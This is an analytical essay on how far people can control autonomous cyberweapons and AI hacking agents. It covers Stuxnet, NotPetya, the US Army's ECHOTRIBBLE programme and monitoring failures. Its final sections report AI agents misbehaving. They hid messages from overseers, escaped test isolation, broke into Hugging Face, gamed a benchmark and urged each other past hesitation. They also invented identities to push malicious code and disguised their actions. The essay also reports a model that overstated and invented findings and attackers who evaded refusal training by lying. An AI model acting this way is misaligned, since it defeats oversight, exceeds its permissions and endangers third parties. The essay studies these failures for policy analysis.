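About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, attackers disabled modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces used the network, as did households and businesses across Europe. Viasat reported that the attack hit several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The German manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, though the turbines kept running.

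In May 2022, Britain, the United States and the European Union attributed the attack to Russia. The US government said it was meant to disrupt Ukrainian military command and that the effects in other countries were spillover. That is a reasonable inference from the timing and from who used the network, but no Russian order or plan has become public, so nobody outside the operation knows whether its commander considered the other users.

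Nayak and colleagues count the attack among autonomous operations because of AcidRain, the program that wiped the modems, but Viasat's account suggests that people worked their way through the network's management systems and gave the destructive commands themselves. The harm spread beyond Ukraine because customers elsewhere used the system under attack, and it would have spread for the same reason if software had made every choice.

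NotPetya's damage spread from one company's network to another, while the damage from the Viasat attack stayed on one network. Even with a perfect map of that network, the attackers would have had to accept the harm to its other users or find a way to separate them from the Ukrainian ones.

Other equipment and people often rely on the computer that a cyberweapon attacks. In 2009 the US National Academies concluded that the effects on them, called indirect effects, are almost always more consequential than the direct effects on the computer itself. Indirect effects are often the purpose of the attack, so a designer cannot simply rule them out. It is difficult to cause only the wanted ones, because a weapon that examines a computer may find no sign of who depends on it.

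### Whether design can keep the damage within bounds

None of these cases proves that a cyberweapon must escape its designer's control. Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin argued in 2017 that cyberweapons are not inherently indiscriminate, and Kaminska and colleagues build on their argument. According to Bellovin, Landau and Lin, a weapon can be used with discrimination only if people can direct it at explicitly designated targets and it minimizes significant harm to everything else. Meeting these conditions takes careful design and very detailed intelligence. The designer has to know what distinguishes the target, so that the weapon can confirm it is in the right place before it acts. The designer also has to know what else depends on the target.

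They support the argument with four attacks that did no significant damage beyond their targets. Two were floods of internet traffic that overwhelmed sites in Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008. The others were Stuxnet and North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures in 2014. Switzerland similarly told a UN working group in January 2020 that most cyber operations had been technically precise, although some recent ones had caused unintended harm.

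This is good evidence that cyberattacks can be precise, but much weaker evidence about weapons that run on their own. In a traffic-flooding attack, people choose the target. At Sony, the attackers spent months exploring the network and deciding what to take and destroy before a worm wiped the disks. Of the four, only Stuxnet had to recognise its target without contact with its operators. Fast16, which became public nine years after the article, is arguably another example, since it too had a narrow rule for doing damage.

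NotPetya's makers did not try to limit the damage, so it is not evidence against the argument. Kaminska and colleagues contrast it with Stuxnet, which infected the oil company Chevron without harming its systems. The former White House counterterrorism chief Richard Clarke joked that Stuxnet seemed to have been written by "a team of Washington lawyers". Kaminska and colleagues want states to review the design of every such operation before launch. Under their proposed norm, a state that let damage spread through a coding error would violate the norm as much as a state that intended the damage.

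The Morris worm is a harder case for the argument, because Morris did build limits and they failed. Bellovin, Landau and Lin also require that the way a weapon spreads must not seriously disrupt bystanders. They judge that the Morris worm would fail this test and Stuxnet would pass it easily. But Morris thought his worm would pass too. Such a requirement is only reliable if someone properly checks that the weapon meets it, and Morris released the worm without an independent check. Even Stuxnet may have passed less easily than Bellovin, Landau and Lin assumed, since Zetter reports that it crashed computers outside Natanz.

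Bellovin, Landau and Lin largely concede that shared systems pose a difficulty. In their example, an attack on a foreign ministry's mail server also cuts off the health ministry, which uses the same server, even though the weapon has found exactly the right machine. If the commander knows that the health ministry uses the server, the law of armed conflict requires a judgement about whether the military gain justifies the harm. If nobody has discovered the connection, that judgement will not be made, and the weapon cannot compensate for the omission.

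Limits in a weapon's design do even less to prevent reuse, since whoever takes the tool can leave them out. Software remains after an attack, so a victim can recover and study it, and a handful of private researchers took Stuxnet apart in their spare time. Bellovin, Landau and Lin treat reuse as a separate problem and suggest, among other measures, that an attacker could disclose the flaw a weapon exploits once the weapon has served its purpose, so that everyone can repair it. An intelligence agency would then have to give up a tool it may want again, and do so before someone steals it. They also acknowledge that many people do not install repairs, and WannaCry soon hit computers that had not been repaired.

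In *A review of Bellovin/Landau/Lin's paper on Cyber Weapons* (2016), the security blog CyberSecPolitics objected that the history of cyberattacks did not support an early draft's conclusions about proliferation. WannaCry, which came less than a year later, is strong evidence that the danger of proliferation was real, though it does little to support the proposed remedy.

A more general objection is that a limit works only for conditions the designer foresaw. Perkovich and Levite (2017) note in *Understanding Cyber Conflict* that military planners need to predict a weapon's effects to trust that it will work and to avoid unintended consequences. But they add that the effects of cyberweapons may be too uncertain to predict with confidence. No designer could have listed every network that Stuxnet or NotPetya would enter.

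The objection goes too far when applied to the damaging function itself. A weapon that does damage only when it finds a close match to one known target will do none on a computer its designer never imagined. The designer has to describe the target closely enough that other computers do not match the description, but does not have to foresee them all. Stuxnet's designers managed this, which is why it did little harm even though it spread widely.

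The objection holds for everything outside that function. A close match doesn't show the strain that spreading puts on other machines, which was all of the harm in 1988, or who else relies on the target. The match can also be misleading, as fast16's would have been in an American weapons laboratory. The designer therefore has to foresee these conditions, or somebody has to be watching when they arise.

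Attackers also do not always want precision. Bellovin, Landau and Lin accept that a targeted weapon may take significantly more work and intelligence than an indiscriminate one. They attribute much of Stuxnet's restraint to its designers' need for secrecy, since damage elsewhere might have led somebody to investigate. NotPetya's attackers did not need to keep it hidden, since it displayed a message on every screen it locked.

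## What operators can know and do while the weapon is running

When a designer has failed to foresee a problem, the operator is the last person who might notice it in time to limit the damage. To do that, the operator needs knowledge of how the weapon works, current information about what it is doing, enough time to interpret that information, and a working abort (a way to stop the weapon after release). An operator can lack any of these, and each is of little use without the others, since an operator who cannot see that anything is wrong has no reason to use the abort.

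### Running a tool that someone else wrote

The people who release a cyberweapon often did not write it. Criminals routinely use software written by others. The people behind Golden Cash, a botnet (a network of infected computers under remote control) that came to light in 2009, auctioned infected machines to other criminals through a website. The buyers had neither written the software they were directing nor chosen the computers it ran on. States divide the work too, and if Sanger's sources were right about Stuxnet, even the president's advisers did not know whose changes were in the version they were running.

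The campaign group Article 36 says that users of a weapon don't need to be programmers, as long as they understand its target profile and how it will behave in its surroundings. The group wants states to prohibit weapons that their operators cannot effectively understand.

This standard is sensible but harder to meet than it sounds. An operator could learn from a briefing that Stuxnet attacked a certain arrangement of motor drives. But to know what else might match that description, the operator would need the designers' knowledge of industrial equipment or a way to ask one of them.

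### Knowing what a weapon will do and knowing why

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR, Arthur Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes between the predictability and the understandability of an AI system. Predictability is how well people can foresee what the system will do in given conditions, and understandability is how well they can grasp why it does it. An operator can have either without the other. The distinction also applies to software without AI.

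Suppose a program will shut down one of ten servers in an enemy headquarters. If it picks the server at random, the operator understands the rule completely but cannot predict which server will go down. If a trained AI model picks the server, and it picked server three in every test, the operator can predict server three with some confidence but does not know why the model picks it.

With the random version, the operator knows the weapon will attack one of the ten servers, so a commander who could accept the loss of any of them can accept this weapon. The trained version is riskier than its test results suggest. The model may have chosen server three in the tests because it was the busiest. If so, and the busiest server on the day of the attack holds a military hospital's records, the model will select that one. The operator could not foresee this from the test results alone, but an operator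 who understood how the model chooses would know when to stop relying on them.

Understanding how a weapon works does not always limit uncertainty about what it will do. The Morris worm's one-in-seven rule was simple, but it was hard to predict how many copies the worm would make.

Predictability also comes in degrees. IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* says that nothing short of a law of physics is absolutely predictable, and treats predictability as relative to the task limits a system was designed for. A weapon may be highly predictable on the equipment its makers tested and much less so elsewhere. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, add that predictability covers a system's incorrect outcomes as well as its correct ones. A weapon that reliably hits the wrong computer is predictable, so predictability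 alone doesn't justify releasing a weapon.

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see, but not how it turns one into the other. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that such systems will always be somewhat unpredictable, because nobody can be completely confident how they will behave in a particular deployment. Kroll, in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, rejects the idea that some software is impossible to understand. Kroll argues that people can always examine a program's mechanism, and can also understand it at a higher level through its design and goals or through its inputs and outcomes. In Kroll's view, when a system is opaque, it is usually because someone with power has kept it that way.

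Kroll's argument fits weapons with fixed rules well. Outside analysts worked out Stuxnet's trigger conditions from the finished program, without help from its makers. If the operator of such a weapon does not understand it, the likely causes are secrecy, haste or a poor briefing, all of which an organisation can fix. But an explanation that takes specialists months to produce is no use to an operator during an attack. For a trained model, the operator of the ten-server program already had something close to a description of goals and past outcomes, and it did not explain why the model selected server three.

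Military lawyers have not settled how much explanation of an AI's decisions they need. After a US Cyber Command legal conference in April 2026, the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asked whether an AI process can legally count as discriminating between lawful targets and civilians if nobody can explain its outcome.

### A picture of what the weapon is doing

Operators follow a running weapon through an interface. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes this as the physical link between the person and the system, made up of the screens, buttons and software an operator uses to monitor a process, change its settings or override it. With a cyberweapon, much of the data on the screen may come from the weapon itself, so if the software has mistaken one computer for another, its report will contain the same mistake.

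Cyberspace itself makes it even harder for operators to follow and influence a running weapon, partly because a map of a network can be wrong an hour after someone draws it. *Cyber C2* (Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Australian defence scientists, concludes that cyberspace is largely inscrutable to commanders because it has an enormous variety of parts that depend on each other, people can change it easily, and information moves through it very fast. This, the paper concludes, limits how far commanders can influence it. The paper is a conceptual argument without measurements, but the history of NotPetya and Stuxnet fits it well.

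If the target network has no outside connection, the operator gets no reports from the weapon. Stuxnet's operators could see very little of what the worm did at Natanz unless they had other intelligence, though they could see a lot of what it did in places that didn't matter.

Drones that fly without a radio link pose the same problem. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. It had no link to any person at the time. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that nobody can verify what such drones detected or targeted, even afterwards. Software can make later verification easier by keeping a log, but outsiders may obtain the log,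 as security researchers did with Stuxnet's.

This example shows why a commander may not want reports even when the network would allow them. The victim's defenders might notice any message the weapon sends home, and a log is evidence for whoever finds it. *Meaningful Human Command*, a 2026 paper on military robots, also warns that letting an operator watch constantly and step in at once gives an adversary more ways to attack the system. A commander therefore has to weigh control against secrecy and security before release, and will often choose secrecy for a covert operation.

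### Too fast to judge, or too slow to watch

Even with perfect information, an operator needs time to act. NotPetya brought down a large bank's network in less than a minute, before a person could have read the first alarm and responded.

In an earlier work with the same main title, *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) points out that systems can also be too slow for people, whose attention drifts when a system lies dormant or does almost nothing for long periods. Stuxnet's second sabotage routine would have been both too slow and too fast to supervise easily. Even with a live connection, an operator would have had to stay alert for about 13 days to catch a disturbance that lasted 15 minutes.

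Devitt proposes doing the careful thinking before release, when nobody is in a hurry. The proposal is based on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would work through the weapon's possible decisions in simulation, with fast systems slowed down and slow ones sped up, and then authorise certain actions in certain conditions. This is better than asking somebody to approve an attack in two seconds, but it relies on the simulation resembling the real network. Devitt also leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to satisfy the law.

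### MonsterMind and automatic retaliation

The best-known public example of a plan to remove people for the sake of speed is MonsterMind, a programme that Snowden attributed to the NSA in an interview with the journalist James Bamford that WIRED published in August 2014. Algorithms would search huge stores of data about internet traffic, learn to separate normal traffic from attacks, and block a foreign attack instantly. The programme could also have launched a counterattack without human involvement.

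These details come from one source. Zetter (2014) called them scant, and the NSA declined to discuss the specifics. Bamford's article described the programme as "in the works", and no public evidence shows that the agency finished it.

Software only has to recognise an attack to block it, but to retaliate it also has to identify the attacker. The cryptographer Matt Blaze told Zetter that if the NSA knows how a malicious program generates its attacks, it may be able to spot them from patterns in the data. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* quotes Snowden's example of misidentifying the attacker, in which someone in China makes an attack appear to come from Russia: "And then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital."

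The objection is strong, because evidence about who is responsible usually comes after the attack. A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2010 that tracing might help to show, after an attack, where it had originated, but that tracing every interaction was impractical. Blocking the wrong computer is also a much smaller mistake than attacking it, since the defender can usually unblock it.

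People misidentify attackers too. Snowden also alleged that in 2012 NSA hackers trying to break into a major Syrian router accidentally disabled it, cutting off much of the country's internet access. According to Reason's *New Snowden Profile in Wired Reveals New NSA Secrets Like 'MonsterMind'*, people had suspected President Bashar al-Assad, among others. A person who had to approve MonsterMind's counterattack within seconds would have had the same misleading address as the software. Requiring human approval would have helped only if that person could also wait, ask for other intelligence and decide not to counterattack.

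### Stopping a weapon after release

A built-in abort command can still fail, because it has to reach every copy of the weapon in time to prevent harm. WannaCry's kill switch was triggered by accident, too late for people whose files were already locked.

A stop order can work on a large scale if the copies are connected. In 2011 the FBI and the non-profit Internet Systems Consortium took over the servers that controlled a criminal botnet called Coreflood. With a court's permission, they sent shutdown commands to the infected computers. The commands worked, but people other than the botnet's operators sent them, so a weapon designer may see an abort function as a risk to the mission.

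In 2012, the computer scientist Enn Tyugu of Tallinn University of Technology recounted the Coreflood case in one of the earliest analyses of how people could command intelligent cyberweapons. Tyugu considered agents, which are programs that can act on their own initiative, communicate and respond to their surroundings. People would give the agents general goals, and the agents would work out the detailed plans. Tyugu described command as a loop in which an order changes the weapon's behaviour, the behaviour has effects, and the commander adjusts the order after receiving information about those effects. The commander loses control if any part of this loop fails.

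Tyugu expected several kinds of failure:

- An agent might misinterpret a command. Tyugu thought this might be the most common failure but also the easiest to avoid in principle, by keeping the command language simple.
- It might misread its situation. This is harder to avoid, because the agent works in networks that its designers may not know. Tyugu suggested restricting it to familiar systems.
- It might set the wrong priorities after a false alarm, much as a person acts badly in a panic.
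- It might lose contact with its commander.
- Several agents working together might negotiate plans, or even form coalitions, that nobody wanted. People would be able to observe only part of the communication between them.

Tyugu concluded that software becomes harder to control as it becomes more intelligent, and that formally verifying the safety of autonomous cyberweapons is practically impossible. The remaining safeguards were strict constraints and careful testing, although Tyugu admitted that nobody could verify that the agents would always obey the constraints. Tyugu also considered building in a way to force the agents' destruction, or having them destroy themselves if they received no communication from their commander for some time.

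Self-destruction after lost contact is a good rule for a weapon that normally has a connection, but it would have made Stuxnet useless, because losing contact was part of the plan. In a network with no outside connection, an automatic stop can work only if it depends on something the software can detect by itself, such as the date, which Stuxnet used.

Tyugu's paper contains arguments but no experiments, and parts of it are speculative. It ends with a scenario for 2045, which Tyugu called rather extreme, in which attacking and defending agents start a cyber conflict with each other on their own. It also describes Stuxnet as an intelligent program that planned its actions, when in fact Stuxnet followed prewritten instructions. But the paper's list of failures is still relevant. Misread situations and lost contact were already problems for fixed-rule weapons, and the other failures became more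 plausible once AI agents began to exceed their tasks in practice.

### How well people supervise automated systems

An operator with all four things could still use them badly. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, leads to errors of commission, in which people follow a system's bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. Omission is the greater danger for someone watching a weapon that normally runs without help. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a system's output even when they have good evidence that the system is more reliable than they are.

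In the largest experiment on this in a military setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify an aircraft, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some were told that the adviser was highly competent, and others that it was less so.

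People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Short training courses might therefore teach operators just enough to make them overconfident. The difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and the adviser's described competence also affected reliance.

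But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, with nothing at stake. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, therefore ran the same experiment on future officers. In May 2025 they emailed 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, meaning that they came closer to relying on it as much as was warranted.

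This is encouraging, though the study cannot prove that military training was the cause. The cadets volunteered, and the median participant spent 12 minutes on the survey. None of them had to make the decision during an attack.

Other evidence suggests that automation bias depends heavily on who does the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the bias was much weaker in the studies of this kind that did find it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size and persistence of the bias also seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

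The effect of time pressure is less clear. Horowitz and Kahn treat it as well established but did not test it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice to pathologists, calls the evidence ambiguous and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. It also reports that difficulty in checking the AI's output may contribute to the bias. If so, an operator whose only information comes from the weapon is at risk of the bias even without a deadline.

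An operator is likely to be least vigilant with a weapon that has passed every test. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

There is little research on people who work in cyber operations, and what exists concerns defence. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes analysts who at first checked every alert from an AI assistant, CyberAlly, by hand. They later let it handle routine tasks, such as sorting suspicious emails, while people still supervised the response to critical incidents. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that analysts often receive large numbers of alerts of uneven quality with too little context, and that few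 studies have tested how showing analysts the system's confidence affects their decisions.

No public study appears to have measured how well people supervise an offensive cyberweapon. The defensive studies probably make supervision look easier than it would be for an attacker, because defenders can usually inspect their own computers. An attacker who doubts the weapon's report from inside a foreign network may have no way to check it.

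### When fixed software is steadier than a person

Some defenders of automation reply that people are unpredictable too, especially in a hurry, so a well-tested rule may be safer than a tired operator. A good example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Kahn and colleagues recount that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and replaced it with a wrong one.

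The Patriot, an American air-defence missile, is an example on the other side. Two accidents in 2003 killed three people. According to Horowitz and Kahn, an automated aid made an identification error, and the organisation's habit of deferring to the automated settings helped turn it into a disaster. So neither the person nor the software is reliably safer.

Fixed rules have an advantage over trained models here. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) explains that a small change in a trained model's input can cause a chaotic change in its output, which makes the model harder to verify than deterministic software (software that always gives the same output for the same input). But deterministic software can also contain mistakes. The IEET paper calls software notoriously unreliable and notes that companies often release it with thousands of errors, some of them known.

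The case for fixed software is convincing when the rule depends on signs that reliably identify the target, the designers have tested the rule on equipment like the target's, and the surroundings have not changed significantly. Stuxnet's rule for damage nearly met these conditions. A person watching the motors at Natanz could hardly have chosen when to cause damage more consistently than the software did, and might well have chosen the wrong moment under pressure.

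The case is much weaker for software that spreads through unfamiliar networks, because its designers cannot test it there. The case also fails when an adversary can produce the signal that triggers the rule. If MonsterMind had fired back at whichever computer an attack seemed to come from, it would have done so every time, even when the computer belonged to a hospital.

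## What changes when an AI model makes the decisions

An AI model might avoid some of the mistakes that fixed rules cause. If it found patient records on a computer it was about to attack, it could hold back even though nobody had written a rule about hospitals. But the same flexibility allows it to do harmful things that nobody thought to prohibit.

### From written rules to learned behaviour

People give an AI agent a goal and permissions, such as which tools and networks it may use. The agent's model then picks each action, and its training determines how it picks. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, quotes an IBM definition that distinguishes agents, which show "goal-driven behavior and adaptability", from older AI models, which work "within predefined constraints". *Grand Challenges in Agentic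 AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), a research agenda from West Point, reports that such agents already plan and carry out complex tasks in cyberspace outside the laboratory.

Developers train an agent's model instead of writing the agent's choices into it. In reinforcement learning, one of the main training methods, the developer has the model attempt many tasks, scores the results, and adjusts the numbers inside the model to make whatever led to a high score more likely. The developer chooses the tasks and the scoring, but the model picks up whatever habits happen to score well. An engineer could point to the instruction that made Stuxnet wait about 13 days before disturbing the motors, but there is no equivalent instruction that makes an agent attack one server and leave another alone.

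| Decision | Weapon with fixed rules | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as the target | The designer lists measurable signs | People describe the target, and the model judges whether something fits |
| How to get there | The designer writes a rule for spreading | The model picks a route |
| What to do about something unforeseen | Nobody decided, so the software does nothing or applies a rule that doesn't fit | The model works out a response |
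| What a reviewer can read beforehand | Every condition and every response | The goal, the permissions and the results of tests |

An agent has an advantage over fixed rules because it can adapt to change. Fast16 and Stuxnet's first routine both depended on details that their targets could change at any time. An agent might have worked out what had changed and continued. In principle, it might also recognise a reason to stop that its designers had not listed, which no fixed rule can do.

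A drawback of using an AI model is that nobody can inspect its decisions before release. With the designers' help, a military lawyer could have reviewed each of Stuxnet's trigger conditions. A lawyer reviewing an agent can read its goal and permissions, but has to rely on tests to find out what the model will do with them. Tests show only how the model behaved in situations the testers set up, and people choose an agent because they expect it to meet others.

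### ECHOTRIBBLE

The US Army is trying to buy a weapon of this kind. Its Cyber Command, which runs the Army's defensive and offensive cyber operations, calls the programme ECHOTRIBBLE. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), published in The Intercept on 19 October, describes the programme using documents the command wrote for potential contractors. The command's stated aim is to have AI agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and capable of "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". In a question-and-answer document, it told companies that the programme was "primarily focused" on offensive missions, and that neutralising a target could mean disabling it permanently or temporarily, or deleting it.

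Part of this, including the requirement for minimal human oversight, was already public and doesn't rest on a leak. The Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, which runs the effort with the command's technology centre, had put event pages and slides on its website. According to one of those pages, quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" and work in contested networks, cloud systems and systems with no outside connection.

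The organisers presented the programme to 43 people from 29 organisations in Augusta, Georgia, on 24 June. Companies sent in 65 white papers, and five companies gave presentations in early October. An assessment team chose one bid on 8 October. The centre has not named the winner, but it said on its website that a statement of work and a contract would follow.

The June slides gave about 23 November as the date for a prototype, roughly six months after the start of work. The company had no contract on 8 October, less than seven weeks before that date, so the date had probably slipped already. Nobody appears to have reported since then whether the company signed a contract or delivered anything.

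Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a detailed summary of The Intercept's article, describes how the agents would behave. They would move from device to device, much like a worm, until they found the target, and would effectively delete themselves when finished. They would report back to the Army as little as possible to stay hidden. The Army could program some "predefined triggers" for what and where to attack, but the software would also have to be capable of "Self-Directed Behavior".

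If this is accurate, ECHOTRIBBLE would combine rules written by people with decisions made by a trained model. The triggers resemble Stuxnet's narrow rule for when to cause damage. But Stuxnet did the same few things, chosen by its designers, on every computer it passed through, while an agent that works out its own route may do things that nobody chose.

Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, told The Intercept, "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" Anderson imagined an enemy running its operation from the computers of an American water utility. An agent that went through the utility to reach the enemy might take the utility down too, even if its trigger identified the final target perfectly.

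William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the RAND Corporation, doubted that an agent would know when to stop. According to Bot Mutiny, he thinks current public AI lacks the deep knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, called the plan "incredibly dangerous". His view is unsurprising, since he founded an organisation that wants a moratorium on AI development, but he based it on the fact that agents have attacked systems that were not their intended targets.

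Officials have described their use of AI much more cautiously. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, told a conference in October that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop". *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that people watch the AI agents do routine tasks, and a board inside the command decides which agents may work unsupervised. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), Novotny, an official at the separate US Cyber Command, promised that the command would "never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool" and then find that it had "just turned something on".

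These statements could be consistent with the plan. ECHOTRIBBLE had not reached the contract stage when Eubank spoke, so all current work could well have had a human in the loop. Novotny's promise depends on what counts as out of the loop. A commander who releases an agent after weeks of planning has not turned something on by accident, even if nobody can reach the agent afterwards.

Eubank also said that an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. Checking all of that work properly would take up much of the time saved, so the board will always have a reason to let another agent run unsupervised.

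Most of the information needed to determine how much control people would have over ECHOTRIBBLE is not public. The public record does not show which AI model the agents would use, how the Army would test them, or whether an operator could abort. Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions about preventing accidental damage. Above all, nobody has publicly explained what "minimal" means. It might mean that a person approves only the damaging step, or that people make no decisions after release.

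### An espionage campaign with people at the decision points

At least one state has reportedly used AI agents against real targets. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts, a handful of them successful, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

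The way the attackers divided the work between people and software is informative because they could divide it however they liked. But this was not an autonomous cyberweapon, since they stole information, did no reported damage, and stayed in contact with the model throughout.

Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic inferred this from the pace and number of requests, which at times reached several operations per second. People kept four decisions for themselves:

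- which organisations to target
- whether to go from looking for weaknesses to breaking in
- whether to use stolen login details to go further into a network
- what data to take and keep

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude went through a stolen database for two to six hours, and a person spent five to twenty minutes approving what to keep.

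The 80 to 90 per cent figure is a share of the work, and it understates the people's importance. They made most of the decisions that a commander would put in an order. But they based those decisions on summaries the model had written. Nobody can check hours of machine-speed work in ten minutes, so each approval depended on the quality of the summary.

In its summaries, Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check every result, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

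If an AI model reports a false finding, a spy loses some time, but a weapon that destroys whatever it identifies as the target could attack the wrong computer with nobody there to check. A fixed rule can also select the wrong target when a sign happens to match, but a model can act on a sign that doesn't exist. Anthropic gave no error rate, and the problem may be smaller now because models have improved a great deal since September 2025. Even a small error rate would still matter in a weapon that nobody supervises.

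The campaign also makes it harder to say who the designer is. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful work, which is a kind of control at design time. The attackers built their own system around the model and got past this training by lying about who they were and what the work was for. They were therefore using a model whose behaviour they had not shaped, without Anthropic's knowledge.

Anthropic had one kind of control that the makers of ordinary malware lack. It banned the attackers' accounts as it found them, over about ten days. It could do this because the attackers depended on its service. No company could cut off a weapon this way if the weapon were running inside a network with no outside connection.

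The account is limited as evidence because it comes from one company, Anthropic, which could see only the use of its own model and also presents that model as a defence against such attacks. But much of it is unflattering to Anthropic, whose safeguards failed and whose product misled its users, and that makes it more believable.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, two organisations discovered that agents they were testing had targeted real systems or people. Both organisations wanted to measure how well AI models can hack, partly to work out what safeguards the models need, and neither was building a weapon.

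OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The company had reduced the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. It allowed the agents to install software packages through an internal service, but not to use the internet. Most agents were supposed to work alone.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents instead found a way to leave messages for one another and got onto the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them pass the test, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Separately, they gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

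OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. The first message between agents dates from 12 May, and later that month an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who dealt with it did not know about the messages. They had the affected service rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. The agents soon found a new way to communicate.

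Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, and the company linked them to the intrusion the next day. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" and the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym.

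The later investigation found that the hardest tasks contributed heavily to the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

Many of the agents already had the right answer but continued because they had read online that the test also checked how an agent found it. OpenAI's own version did not check this, so these agents spent days attacking another company without improving their scores.

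Training had made this kind of behaviour more likely. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved, it found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the system's limits had become more common as training went on, and that the training had then reinforced them. McFarland's view that a program's learning process expresses its operator's intent is hard to defend here, because OpenAI intended to reward agents for solving tasks but ended up rewarding some of them for cheating.

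The agents also influenced one another. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This closely resembled the unwanted coalitions that Tyugu had warned about. OpenAI could read the agents' written reasoning and far more of their communication than Tyugu expected, but it connected this evidence only after the break-in.

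### The AI Security Institute's 19 actions

The second case came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI had set agents a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, in a simulated network. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability.

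According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It invented several online identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

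The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI noticed them on the 28th, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving one of its systems. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the agents as they worked. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

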